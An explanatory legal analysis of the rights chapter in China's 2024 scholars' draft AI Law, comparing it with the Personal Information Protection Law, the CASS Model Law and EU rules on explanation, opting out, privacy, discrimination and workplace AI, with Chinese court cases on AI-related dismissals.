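# Protections for users and individuals in China's 2024 scholars' draft AI Law

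## What the draft is and whom it would protect

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. Its ministries have issued rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and text generators, and several groups of academics have proposed a single overarching statute. One group published its proposal on 16 March 2024. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing, led the work with five law academics from other universities and Cheng Ying, an engineer at a government research institute. Their proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles in nine chapters. Much of it concerns industrial policy, safety duties and regulators. The third chapter sets out rights for people who use AI or are affected by its decisions.

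This "scholars' draft" has no legal force, but such texts can influence legislation. Scholars usually supply two or three drafts before China passes an important law, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times, and everyone in Zhang's group had worked on legislation before. Webster and Zhou are more guarded in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, writing that some scholars' drafts feed into the official text and others do not. They cite the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) as a cautionary example. Scholars drafted a version in 2005 at a government office's request, but the effort stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, the technology had changed so much that little of the draft survives in the final law.

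The PIPL, in force since 1 November 2021, is the main protection that a person in China can already invoke against an automated system, so it is the baseline for judging what the scholars' draft offers. Its duties fall on the "personal information handler", meaning whoever decides why and how to process someone's data. The law protects people whose data is processed even if they are not the handler's customers.

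A rival proposal, the Model Law, comes from a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body. The team released version 1.0 in August 2023 and had reached version 2.0 by May 2024. Zhou described version 2.0 in 杨, 张 and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a set of short journal essays by contributors to both proposals. Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, whose multilingual edition dates from 28 June 2025, includes clauses on end users' rights and whistleblower protection. The Model Law centres on a "negative list" of kinds of AI that people would need a licence to develop or provide. Other providers above a certain number of users would only have to register.

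### Where official legislation stands

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan that listed an AI bill it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature's permanent body. More than three years later, China still has no national AI law.

The plans for 2026, both public since 11 May, are worded more loosely. 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), an interview feature in the newspaper Legal Daily, reproduces them. The State Council plans to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee plans for the relevant bodies to continue research and drafting, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. Zhi Zhenfeng, a CASS legal scholar, told the paper that China makes rules field by field first and will pass a unified law once conditions are ripe.

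Officials have since sounded more hurried. On 31 July 2026, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised a faster legislative process for the AI law, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a brief on the technology news site 钛媒体. In October, 程 (2026) reported in *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* that a new national plan for digital development put AI first in its list of basic laws to advance. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report on the press conference by the news outlet Caixin (财新网), gives no date for a bill.

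So a bill looks more likely than it did a year or two ago, but there is no particular reason to expect it to follow Zhang's text. The CASS team has since revised its proposal, and a group at Zhejiang University published another in October 2026. The scholars' draft is best read as a detailed proposal that legislators could borrow from.

### The rights chapter

In an essay in 杨 and colleagues, Zhang writes that the chapter's purpose is to ensure that no technical innovation comes at the cost of individual rights. Zhang singles out equality, the right to know, privacy and the right to refuse, and adds a concern for people left behind by the digital divide. In the same essay, Zhang calls for lighter duties on providers and some tolerance for error, so that Chinese companies can catch up. In a longer article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》* (张, 2024), Zhang names promoting development as the law's goal and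 human-centredness as a quality its design should have. Both aims appear sincere, but they conflict, most visibly in the exclusions discussed below.

| Article | Whom it names | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Users | Reasonable measures against bias by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity or economic capacity |
| 33 | Users | Information on the provider, the system's workings, limits and risks, and the available remedies |
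| 34 | Individuals; users for advance warnings of risk | Privacy, access to and correction or deletion of personal data, limits on profiling |
| 35 | Users for opting out; any individual or organisation significantly affected for the rest | Opting out of AI, an explanation, refusal of a fully automated decision, a new decision with human involvement |
| 36 | Users | Default ownership of rights in AI-generated content |
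| 37 | Workers | Notice of AI at work, no dismissal or punishment by AI alone |
| 38 | Minors, the elderly, women, disabled people and others with weaker digital access or skills | Suitable services, protection of minors from harmful content and addiction |
| 39 | Users; individuals and organisations where significant interests are at stake | Usable interfaces, help and training |
| 40 | Individuals and organisations | A channel for requests, reasons for a refusal, a lawsuit |

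The middle column is relevant to the chapter's name, which differs between two sources. Zhang's essay calls it the chapter on protecting "individual rights" (个人权益保障), but describes the rights in it as those of AI users. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the heading is "Protection of Users' Rights and Interests". That translation distinguishes "users" from "individuals" elsewhere, sometimes within a single article, which suggests that "users" is the draft's own word and that Zhang was paraphrasing.

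The difference would matter, for example, to a job applicant screened by an employer's AI software, because the employer is the one using the software. If the heading governed the chapter, a company could argue that the applicant has no rights under the chapter. That argument ought to fail for the second half of Article 35 and for Article 40, whose wording extends to individuals and organisations generally. It would probably succeed for Article 33, so the applicant could demand an explanation of a decision but would have no right to the basic facts about the system beforehand. A bill based on the draft could close that gap by replacing one word in Article 33.

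### Developer, provider, user

Whether the draft covers a given situation depends first on Article 94, which defines AI as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour for purposes such as prediction, recommendation, decision-making or generating content. Han Xuzhi, the drafter who wrote about scope in 杨 and colleagues, explains that "simulating intelligent behaviour" alone would cover many ordinary automated systems, and that the list of purposes is there to narrow it. The list seems unlikely to narrow the definition much, because a bank's twenty-year-old scoring formula is also used for prediction and decision-making. The definition doesn't settle whether such a formula simulates intelligence, and a person refused a loan will rarely know what kind of program was used.

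The draft distinguishes between developers, providers and users of AI products and services, each of which can be a person or an organisation. *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (刘 and 马, 2025) quotes the Model Law 3.0 definition of a user, which also covers both individuals and organisations.

These definitions are close to circular, which can cause problems in a case like a loan application. Suppose a bank buys credit-scoring software from a vendor that built it on another company's model. The model company is a developer, the vendor is a provider (and also a developer if it did its own engineering), and the bank is a user. The applicant is only an affected person. Article 35 would still give the applicant a claim to an explanation, but against the provider, a vendor the applicant has never dealt with. If the bank built the software itself, it would be both a developer and a user, and there may be no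 provider unless offering loans with the help of AI counts as "providing" an AI service. Neither arrangement causes trouble under the PIPL, because the bank decides how to process the applicant's data and is therefore the handler in both.

Article 2 extends the law to activity abroad that may affect national security, public interests, or the rights of individuals or organisations in China. Han compares this with the European Union's AI Act, which covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. A Shanghai resident rejected by a foreign hiring platform would therefore have rights under the draft. "In China" here means the mainland, so a Hong Kong resident in the same position would not, unless the system was developed, provided or used on the mainland. Rights under the draft may be hard to enforce abroad. Article 53 of the PIPL requires the foreign handlers it covers to set up an office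 or appoint a representative in China, but the scholars' draft has no equivalent.

Article 95 excludes three things from the law: personal or family use of AI, scientific research, and free and open-source AI. Military AI gets separate rules. The research exclusion is the easiest to defend. Han worries that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties meant for companies. According to Han, if the research results in a product or service for third parties or the public, the law applies to its development as well.

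### Open-source models

The open-source exclusion matters far more in China than it would in most countries, because many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run a copy. In the July 2026 remarks that 钛媒体 carried, the planning agency's spokesperson said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open-source models with around a trillion parameters and that downloads of Chinese models had passed ten billion worldwide.

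A customer who pays for a service built on a free, open-source model should count as covered by the draft. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI", and read literally, this could exempt the company selling the service, because the model inside it is free and open-source. But the service itself is not free, and Han's explanation of the exclusion concerns people who give a model away. They have no real means of controlling what others do with it, and extra duties would damage a part of the industry that China wants to grow. Neither reason fits a company that runs the model on its own servers and bills its customers. Zhang's essay in 杨 and colleagues also supports coverage, since it assigns legal responsibility to whoever builds on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), even an open-source one. Article 90, the draft's rule on liability for foundation models,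 follows that approach and exempts only the provider of the open-source original.

The exclusion is harder to apply in other cases. A chatbot app can be free of charge and run on a model whose weights are public. It is then arguably both "free" and "open source", although Han's reasons for the exclusion do not apply because the operator fully controls the service. The draft also does not define "open source", and a company that publishes weights but keeps its training data and code secret would surely claim the label. An employer might also download a model and run it in-house to rank its staff. Article 37 binds employers directly, and on the narrower reading it would still apply. But the duty to explain in Article 35 falls on a provider, and the only outside provider in this case gave the model away and is exempt.

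The exclusion also weakens the draft's stricter rules for "critical AI". Article 50 includes in this category foundation models above a certain threshold of computing power, size and use. A free open-source model could exceed every threshold and still fall outside the law.

CASS began at the other extreme, with a Model Law 1.0 that treated open-source models like any others. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to Webster and Zhou, objected that the researchers behind such models might lack the resources for continuous compliance. Version 2.0 would allow reduced or waived liability, under certain conditions, for those who provide free and open-source AI. That seems the better design for affected people, because a regulator could still enforce the conditions.

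### Personal and family use

The draft excludes a natural person's use of AI for personal or family affairs. Most people who talk to a chatbot do so for private reasons, such as asking about a rash, a landlord or a child's homework. A provider could therefore argue that it owes these users nothing under Chapter III. If that argument succeeded, the chapter would protect business customers, workers and some affected third parties, but hardly any consumers.

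Han clearly did not intend this. Han's essay argues that the law should concentrate on relationships in which one side has much more digital power than the other, and that the Civil Code should govern what people do at home. By that test, consumers dealing with AI companies are the central case for protection. Han also attaches each exclusion to one kind of activity: research to developing, open source to providing, and home life to using. On that reading, a parent who uses a tutoring app has none of a user's duties, while the company providing the app keeps all of its duties to the parent and the child. The rest of the draft would make little sense otherwise. For example, Article 38 would have providers protect minors from addiction and help the elderly use AI safely, and few people in either group use AI for business.

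Article 95 does not make that distinction, and Han's two models for the article are safer than the article itself. Article 72 of the PIPL exempts a natural person who handles personal information for personal or family affairs, such as keeping friends' phone numbers. That exemption applies to the person holding the data, while the law protects the people the data is about, so the two roles are separate. The scholars' draft uses "user" both for people who owe duties and for people who hold rights, so exempting users can remove their rights along with their duties. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by exempting only the obligations of people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. A Chinese bill could adopt the same wording without compromising Han's purpose.

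Even the sensible reading may leave someone other than the user with less protection. A man who makes a humiliating fake video of a former partner for his own amusement is using AI for personal affairs, so she could not use the draft's rules against him and would have to rely on the Civil Code. Her position under the draft against the company that provided the tool would not change.

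## Getting information, an explanation and a human decision

A person who doesn't know that software took part in a decision has no reason to ask for an explanation. 刘 and 马 make this point about labels on AI-generated content, arguing that only people who know AI was involved can demand an explanation or seek a remedy.

### Finding out that AI is involved

Article 33 is the scholars' draft's main provision on informing users. Providers would have to tell users who the provider is and how to contact it, what the system is for and broadly how it works, and what its limits and risks are, including possible effects on users' rights. They would also have to disclose any licence or official filing, and explain users' rights and remedies. Developers would have to help providers do this. But the article only requires providers to give the information "in an appropriate manner" while providing the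 service, so they could put it all on a help page that users find only after signing up, or never find.

Version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), is stricter about timing. Its Article 35 requires providers to inform users before they start using the AI. Providers must also tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is clear from the situation, and make sure children, the elderly and disabled people can understand the information. But its disclosure list is shorter and omits limitations, risks and the provider's contact details. For someone deciding whether to trust a medical chatbot, the limitations are probably the most useful item. A bill could easily combine the longer list with the earlier deadline.

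Both articles are written for users, so they leave out loan applicants and job candidates whom someone else assesses with AI. Article 48 of Zhang and colleagues' draft would partly help them by requiring providers to add visible labels and give people the necessary information when an AI product might confuse the public. That should cover a cloned voice on the telephone or a chatbot that passes for a human agent. It would be hard to apply to a text message refusing a loan, which looks the same whether a person or an AI made the decision.

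Article 6, one of the draft's general principles, would require users as well as developers and providers to explain the purpose and main workings of AI products, so it would cover a bank that uses another company's model. But the article doesn't name anyone who may demand the information, and it applies "in accordance with law", which probably means that other provisions have to supply the details. A regulator could therefore use it more effectively than a person applying to the bank.

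For now, the applicant's best source is a law already in force, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (PIPL, 2021). Article 17 requires a handler to tell people, before it processes their data, who it is, why and how it will process the data, and how they can exercise their rights. Automated scoring is a way of processing data, so a bank's privacy notice ought to mention it. But the article does not specifically require a warning about automated decisions, and a vague notice might pass. 刘 and 马 argue that, under the PIPL and consumer law, a business that uses generative AI to serve customers should say so at the first contact and, if it processes their data, should also disclose the model's structure and how it reaches decisions.

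Even a good notice may tell an applicant that the bank uses a scoring model without naming the company that built it. Under Article 23 of the PIPL, a bank that passes data to another handler must name the recipient and get the person's separate consent. Article 21, which covers contractors that process data on the bank's behalf, has no such requirement.

The Model Law offers people in this position an unusual alternative. Under Article 32 of version 1.0, anyone with doubts about AI on the negative list could ask the national AI regulator for clarification, even if they weren't a user, and the regulator would have to respond promptly. This would help a loan applicant only if the regulator had put credit scoring on the list.

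### Opting out

Article 35 of the scholars' draft contains two different sets of rights. The first paragraph would let users refuse AI or stop using it, except where it is part of a product's basic functions. Someone could presumably switch off the AI summaries in an email app, but not the AI in a chatbot.

In less obvious cases, the provider has a good deal of control over whether AI counts as a basic function, because it designs the product. A bank that replaces its telephone staff with an AI agent could call the agent a basic function of its customer service. The draft does not define "basic functions" or specify what providers must still offer people who opt out. A provider might close the account of someone who refuses.

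The PIPL has narrower rules that leave less room for this. Under Article 16, a handler can't deny someone a product or service for withholding consent to data processing, unless the processing is necessary to provide it. Article 24 requires businesses that use automated decisions to target marketing or content to offer a version that isn't based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Legislators could adapt the Article 16 rule to protect people who opt out of AI.

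None of this helps the loan applicant avoid being scored, because the right not to use the AI belongs to the user, which here is the bank.

### Explanation, refusal and a new decision

The second paragraph of Article 35 is the one that matters to the applicant, because it isn't limited to users. Of its three rights, only the right to a new decision with human participation has no counterpart in the PIPL. (Employers and state bodies would face separate limits on deciding by AI.)

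| | Scholars' draft, Article 35, first paragraph | Scholars' draft, Article 35, second paragraph | PIPL, Article 24 | Model Law 1.0, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Users | Individuals and organisations | Individuals | Users |
| Against whom | Provider | Provider | Personal information handler | Provider |
| What triggers it | Use of AI outside a product's basic functions | A possible significant effect on legitimate rights and interests | An automated decision that may significantly affect the person; for opting out of targeting, any automated marketing or content push | A large impact on individuals' rights and interests |
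| Must personal information be involved? | No | No | Yes | No |
| What the person gets | Freedom to refuse or stop using the AI | An explanation; refusal of a decision made solely by AI; a new decision with human participation | An explanation; refusal of a decision made only by automated means; an untargeted option or easy refusal | An explanation; a complaint if it is unreasonable |

The draft would add the most protection where the PIPL doesn't apply. Suppose a wholesaler refuses a small company credit because of a score computed from the company's sales records. The company can't use the PIPL, which protects only natural persons, but it could use Article 35. The draft's right to an explanation is also broader because it doesn't depend on a decision. A patient could ask how a diagnostic system works before a doctor relies on it, if the possible effect on the patient is significant.

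The right to a new decision also fills a gap. People can already refuse to let a handler decide by automated means alone, but Article 24 doesn't specify what the handler must do next, so a lender might close the application. Under the draft, the applicant could insist on a new decision.

Model Law 1.0 is much weaker on this point because it gives individuals no right to refuse an automated decision or to have a person redo it. Article 50 would require providers of AI on the negative list to ensure that humans can intervene at any time, but that duty governs how the system operates, and an applicant couldn't use it to get a case reopened. Version 1.0 does have two useful features on explanations that the scholars' draft lacks. Users could complain about an unreasonable explanation, and developers would have to help providers explain. In the scholars' draft, the developers' duty to cooperate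 covers only the general information in Article 33.

Later versions of the Model Law may have narrowed the gap. In 杨 and colleagues, Zhou Hui lists explainability among the general duties of developers and providers, in a chapter outline based on version 2.0. The published summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) doesn't mention rights for users, but Zhou and colleagues present "end-user rights clauses" as new in their summary of version 3.0. They don't describe the clauses there, so the comparison has to rest on version 1.0. According to 刘 and 马, version 3.0 exempts personal and family use of AI, which version 1.0 did not. This change could disadvantage consumers, and it raises the same doubt about private users as Article 95 of the scholars' draft.

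### A refused loan under the three texts

In the earlier example, a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor. The bank enters an applicant's income, debts and repayment record, and the model returns a score of 580. The bank's cut-off is 600, so its system automatically sends a refusal.

Under the PIPL, the bank is the handler and can't avoid its duties by referring the applicant to the vendor. If the vendor processes the data on the bank's behalf, Article 21 requires the bank to supervise it. If the two jointly decide why and how to process the data, Article 20 lets the applicant turn to either, whatever their contract provides. But the bank may not know why the model produced 580. If the bank runs the software on its own computers, the vendor may never process the applicant's data and so have no duties under the PIPL. The bank would then depend on whatever cooperation it had negotiated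 when it bought the model.

The scholars' draft has the opposite problem, because it places the duty on the vendor as the provider. The vendor should be able to explain how the model weighs debts against income, but it may not know the bank's cut-off, and it didn't refuse the loan. If the applicant demanded a new decision, the vendor could have an employee check the score, but it couldn't lend the money, and Article 35 would not oblige the bank to reconsider.

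If the vendor had built its product on another company's model, it too might struggle to explain the score. Cheng Ying, the engineer in the drafting group, argues in 杨 and colleagues that service providers have little control over the technology and shouldn't bear all the legal liability. Cheng is concerned with compensation, but providers' limited control is also a good reason to make developers help with explanations.

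One solution would be to treat the bank as a provider too, because it offers the public a lending service that includes AI. Zheng Zhifeng (2025), another of the drafters, writes in *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制* that users can become providers or developers, and that the classification depends mainly on what counts as using AI, which leaves room for a flexible reading. But a bank that buys software and uses it fits the draft's definition of a user, and its lawyers would surely argue that it is one.

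Under Model Law 1.0, the applicant would probably get nothing directly, because the bank is the user and would hold the right to an explanation from the vendor. That right can still help the applicant, since the bank needs the same information to answer the applicant under the PIPL. The vendor couldn't object that it only supplies technology to the bank, because version 1.0 counts companies that provide technical support for commercial AI services as providers.

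The applicant would do best to start with the PIPL. The scholars' draft would not repeal Article 24 of that law, but would add a claim against the vendor. European law has rules for both companies. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, puts the duty to explain on the "deployer" of certain high-risk systems, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make the decision. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* describes the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's top court held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily. A Chinese bill could get a similar result by extending the draft's Article 35 to organisations that use AI to decide about others.

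### Human review in name only

The bank could try to avoid the applicant's right to reject a decision by having a loan officer glance at each score and confirm it, then arguing that AI had not made the decision "solely". If a court agreed, the applicant would lose that right and probably the right to a new decision, since both seem to cover the same kind of decision. The applicant should still have the right to an explanation, because Article 35 doesn't limit it to decisions made solely by AI. The PIPL has the same weakness, since the right to refuse under Article 24 covers only decisions made by automated means alone.

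The reasoning in SCHUFA offers a better test. A court would look at how much the lender relied on the score, and an employee's routine click would make little difference. Neither the PIPL nor the scholars' draft contains such a test, although a Chinese court could perhaps interpret "solely" this way.

Article 35 sets no standard for the human decision an applicant receives. The reviewer might see only the score, have no authority to overrule it, or be the person who confirmed it the first time. Article 55 would require developers and providers of critical AI to design their systems so that users can supervise them effectively. That might help a conscientious loan officer, but a credit model probably wouldn't count as critical AI unless the regulator took a broad view of personal dignity.

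A Beijing case shows that a court can examine whether a review was more than nominal. It is one of eight AI cases in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection published by the Beijing Internet Court. A user named Tang posted a little over 200 characters of advice online. The platform decided that Tang had used AI without labelling the text, hid the post and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, appealed to the platform without success, and sued for breach of contract.

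The court accepted that the platform could check posts for unlabelled AI content, since its rules were part of the user agreement. The court would normally expect an author to produce some initial evidence, such as a draft or source file, but that was unreasonable here because Tang had written the text on the spot. The platform controlled both the detection tool and the verdict, so it had to prove or explain its finding. It submitted the algorithm's official filing record, but the court couldn't establish that the record was relevant to the dispute.

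The platform's human review didn't persuade the court either. The reviewers had required the text to show very obvious signs of human emotion, a standard the court considered unscientific. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but then withdrew the appeal, and the judgment took effect.

Tang won under contract law, and the court's published account doesn't cite Article 24 of the PIPL. This helped Tang, who didn't have to show that a hidden post and a one-day ban had a "significant" effect, but a rejected loan applicant may have no contract to rely on. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* points out that "typical cases" like Tang's guide courts without binding them, and that China's Supreme People's Court has endorsed only two of the eight, not including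 Tang's.

### What counts as an explanation

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, complain in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the right to an explanation under Article 24 is vague and lacks rules for applying it, so courts have no consistent standard for reviewing explanations. They propose that judges consider four questions in order: whether the effect on the person was significant, whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable in content, whether it was detailed enough for the situation, and what ordinary civil liability should follow.

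The first paragraph of Article 24 prohibits unreasonable price differences, a rule aimed at companies that use customer data to charge some people more than others. The record here is also discouraging. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) report in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* that consumers very rarely win such cases, even though several statutes address the practice.

The scholars' draft would also leave judges to work out what counts as a significant effect, because Article 35 doesn't define it. The provider would decide first whether someone qualifies. 刘 and 马 suggest looking at the risk of the use, with education, employment and welfare benefits among the clear cases. A mortgage refusal ought to qualify too, but a refusal to let someone pay for a phone in instalments is more debatable.

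The draft doesn't set a standard for the explanation either. A provider could give a general description of its model without explaining why the applicant scored 580. A useful answer would identify the factors that lowered the score and the data behind them, so that the applicant could spot a mistake or know what to change. Model Law 1.0 is slightly more specific, since it refers to the system's decision-making processes and methods, but it lets providers take the industry's level of technology into account. The EU's Article 86 comes closer to what an applicant needs because it requires an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Tang ruling supports a similar approach, because the court wanted reasons for the particular finding and wasn't satisfied with paperwork about the algorithm. Under Article 33 of the draft, providers would give users filing information,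 among other things, but they shouldn't be able to present it as an explanation.

Trade secrets would give a vendor another reason to disclose little. Article 23 of the draft protects them, and Article 35 doesn't settle whether secrecy or disclosure should prevail. 刘 and 马 reject demands for complete source code, which would expose secrets without helping most people understand anything. They favour plain-language explanations, but their examples of what Article 24 may require include the weights given to different factors and the formula used. A credit-scoring company would probably regard both as its most valuable secrets.

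According to Ísland.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025), the EU's top court has ruled that companies must explain the procedure and rules they actually applied. As a compromise, if the information includes sensitive business secrets, the company gives it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The scholars' draft has no comparable procedure, so an applicant would have to persuade a judge to devise one.

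## Privacy, equal treatment and protections at work and before the state

A rejected applicant would have to request an explanation or a new decision, but most of the draft's other protections would bind companies, employers and officials without a request.

### Personal data and prompts

Article 34 of the scholars' draft covers privacy and mostly repeats the PIPL. The article's rule on what people type into AI systems closely follows the interim measures on generative AI that several ministries issued in July 2023. Those measures are binding but cover only services that generate text, images or other content for the public.

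| Rule in Article 34 | Closest rule in force | What the draft would change |
|---|---|---|
| Access, copying, correction and deletion on request | PIPL, Articles 45 to 47 | Very little |
| No AI profiling without consent or another legal ground | PIPL, Articles 13 and 24 | Possibly a stricter consent rule |
| Advance warning to users of privacy risks | PIPL, Article 57, which applies once a leak has happened or may have happened | An earlier warning |
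| No collection of non-essential data | PIPL, Article 6; 2023 measures, Article 11 | Very little |
| No unlawful retention or sharing of inputs and usage records | 2023 measures, Article 11 | Coverage of AI that isn't open to the public |

The National People's Congress wrote fuller versions of the first group of rights into the PIPL. Under Article 47, a handler must delete data without being asked once it has served its purpose or the person has withdrawn consent. If deletion is technically difficult, the handler must stop processing the data except to store and secure it. This exception could matter a great deal for AI because a model can memorise someone's address during training, and the developer may have no reliable way to remove it. Neither the PIPL nor the draft settles whether a company that keeps running such a model is still processing the address.

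The profiling rule would bar developers and providers from using AI to analyse people's habits, interests, finances, health or credit without their consent. It has an exception that is hard to interpret in translation. If the exception covers every legal ground in Article 13 of the PIPL, the rule adds little, because that article already allows processing without consent when a contract requires it. If it covers only analysis required by law, a vendor that scores loan applicants would need their consent. The broader reading seems more likely, because the rest of Article 34 mostly defers to existing law. Under either reading, the rule would not bind a bank that only uses the vendor's software.

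Prompts need their own rule because people tell chatbots things they would not put on a form. According to Caixin, China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Article 11 of the 2023 measures, according to the Library of Congress (2023), prohibits providers from unlawfully keeping inputs that can identify a user or giving users' inputs to others. The draft would apply the same prohibitions to services such as an assistant that a vendor supplies for a company's internal use.

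The draft prohibits only "unlawful" retention, so other laws have to supply the limit. Article 19 of the PIPL allows a handler to keep data only for the shortest period its purpose requires, but a company could name training its next model as a purpose. Article 14 requires new consent if the purpose changes, but the company can avoid this by including training in its original terms. Caixin's article argues that users may not understand such terms and that platforms should ask for consent more clearly. A bill could go further and require separate consent for training on prompts.

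The retention rule is also limited to records that can identify the user. If a woman pastes her brother's medical report into a chatbot, the rule protects only her, and her brother would have to rely on the PIPL.

Xia Jianghao (2025) notes in *新就业形态中人工智能的法律规制* that when a service closes, Article 50 of the CASS proposal, Model Law 2.0, would give providers 30 working days to delete users' personal information. The scholars' draft sets no deadline. Article 36 would give the user any rights in AI-generated content unless the user and provider had clearly agreed otherwise.

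### Faces and other biometric data

Article 74 of the draft would allow AI to process biometric data only for a specific purpose, with sufficient necessity and strict protection. These conditions come from Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). The draft would add a preference for other methods wherever they achieve the same purpose, so a housing compound that could issue key cards would have to justify scanning residents' faces. The PIPL requires separate consent for the scan, but this is a weak safeguard when residents need the scan to get home. Article 74 governs the compound's choice of technology, though, and doesn't clearly entitle an individual resident to a card.

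The article would also let people ask an AI provider to block or delete AI-generated biometric information that could identify them or that someone is using maliciously. Caixin reports that a student in Changsha used face-forgery video to steal more than 50,000 yuan from bank cards. A deletion request might prevent further thefts, though it wouldn't recover the money.

### Equal treatment

Article 5 would prohibit developers, providers and users of AI from practising "unreasonable differential treatment". Article 32 would require developers and providers to take reasonable measures against prejudice on six grounds, including gender, age and economic capacity. The list omits disability and health, although disabled people are among the groups in Article 38.

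Economic capacity is the hardest of these grounds to apply, because a lender has good reasons to treat richer and poorer applicants differently. The drafters presumably didn't mean to ban credit scoring, but the draft has no test for separating legitimate distinctions from discriminatory ones. It doesn't define discrimination, list acceptable justifications or assign the burden of proof.

Article 32 also does not settle what happens when a neutral rule harms one group more than another. In Xia's example of delivery platforms, women may deliver more slowly or be more careful about where and when they work. An algorithm that rewards speed and availability will then send them worse orders, even if it has no information about gender. A platform could argue that it applies the same rule to everyone, and Article 32 gives a judge no basis for accepting or rejecting that argument.

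Article 32 does not cover the loan applicant, because it protects users and the bank is the user. Article 5 protects individuals generally and binds the bank, but it is only a broad principle. Article 24 of the PIPL already gives the applicant similar protection by requiring automated decisions based on personal information to be fair.

In the translation on DigiChina's website, Model Law 1.0 has a general ban much like Article 5, but its Article 37 is more practical. Developers would have to prevent harmful bias when they process and label training data, design the model and test it. Providers would have to manage the product's input and output data. These duties aren't limited to bias against users, so they should cover a loan applicant. But version 1.0 names no protected grounds and doesn't define discrimination either.

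Article 42 of Zhang and colleagues' text supplies some of this practical detail. It would require developers and providers to assess potential bias before launch, repeat the assessment after significant changes and keep the report for at least three years. A regulator could inspect the report, but the people the system affects would have no right to see it. Combining Article 42 with the Model Law's stage-by-stage duties, and adding a definition of discrimination, would make a much stronger rule than either proposal now contains.

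### AI as a manager

Article 37 would require employers, when signing a labour contract, to tell workers about the scope, basic functions and legal basis of the AI they use. Employers could not punish or dismiss workers based solely on AI. They also could not use AI to extend working hours illegally, cut into breaks and holidays, or manage staff in ways that infringe their privacy.

The notice would be valuable because workers often can't rely on consent. Article 13 of the PIPL lets an employer process staff data without consent when human resources management requires it under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts. But the draft requires notice only when the contract is signed. Someone hired in 2020 might hear nothing about monitoring software that the employer installs in 2026, and a rejected job candidate would get no notice because they never sign a contract. The rule on working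 hours prohibits only "illegal" extensions, so it adds no limit to those already in labour law.

The references to employers and labour contracts could also exclude couriers and ride-hailing drivers, whom algorithms manage more closely than almost anyone else. Xia describes how the delivery platform Ele.me sorts riders into seven ranks, using data such as punctuality and customer ratings, and ties their commission to the rank. The employment status of such workers is often disputed. In 2021, eight government departments recognised an intermediate category for workers whom a platform manages but whose arrangement doesn't fully meet the conditions for employment. Article 37 doesn't mention this category.

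Existing rules help these workers more. Article 20 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms requires companies that use algorithms to schedule work to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays. Under separate guidance, food-delivery platforms should not assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" and should relax delivery times. A bill could extend Article 37 to anyone whose work an algorithm assigns or evaluates, whatever their contract is called.

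### Dismissals because AI can do the job

Recent disputes have mostly concerned employers dismissing people because AI has taken over their work, which Article 37 barely addresses. Employers have argued that this is a "major change in the objective circumstances", which is a ground for dismissal under the Labour Contract Law. Arbitrators in Beijing and courts in Hangzhou and Guangzhou have all rejected the argument.

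Liu, the Beijing worker, had collected map data by hand since July 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The company switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed the department and dismissed Liu later that year. According to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers* (2026), Beijing's guidelines reserve "major change" for events that a company can't foresee or control, such as natural disasters. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was a deliberate business choice and awarded Liu compensation.

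Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company gave the work to AI and offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan. Zhou sought more in arbitration and won, and the company then lost in two courts. The appeal court held that a major change usually means something like a relocation or merger, and that a reassignment with such a large pay cut was not reasonable.

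The Guangzhou case involved a graphic designer, Wei, who had worked at a technology company for more than three years. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that the company paid Wei 41,000 yuan in severance when AI took over the work. The courts found the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan. The judge added that employers should offer training or another position before ending a contract.

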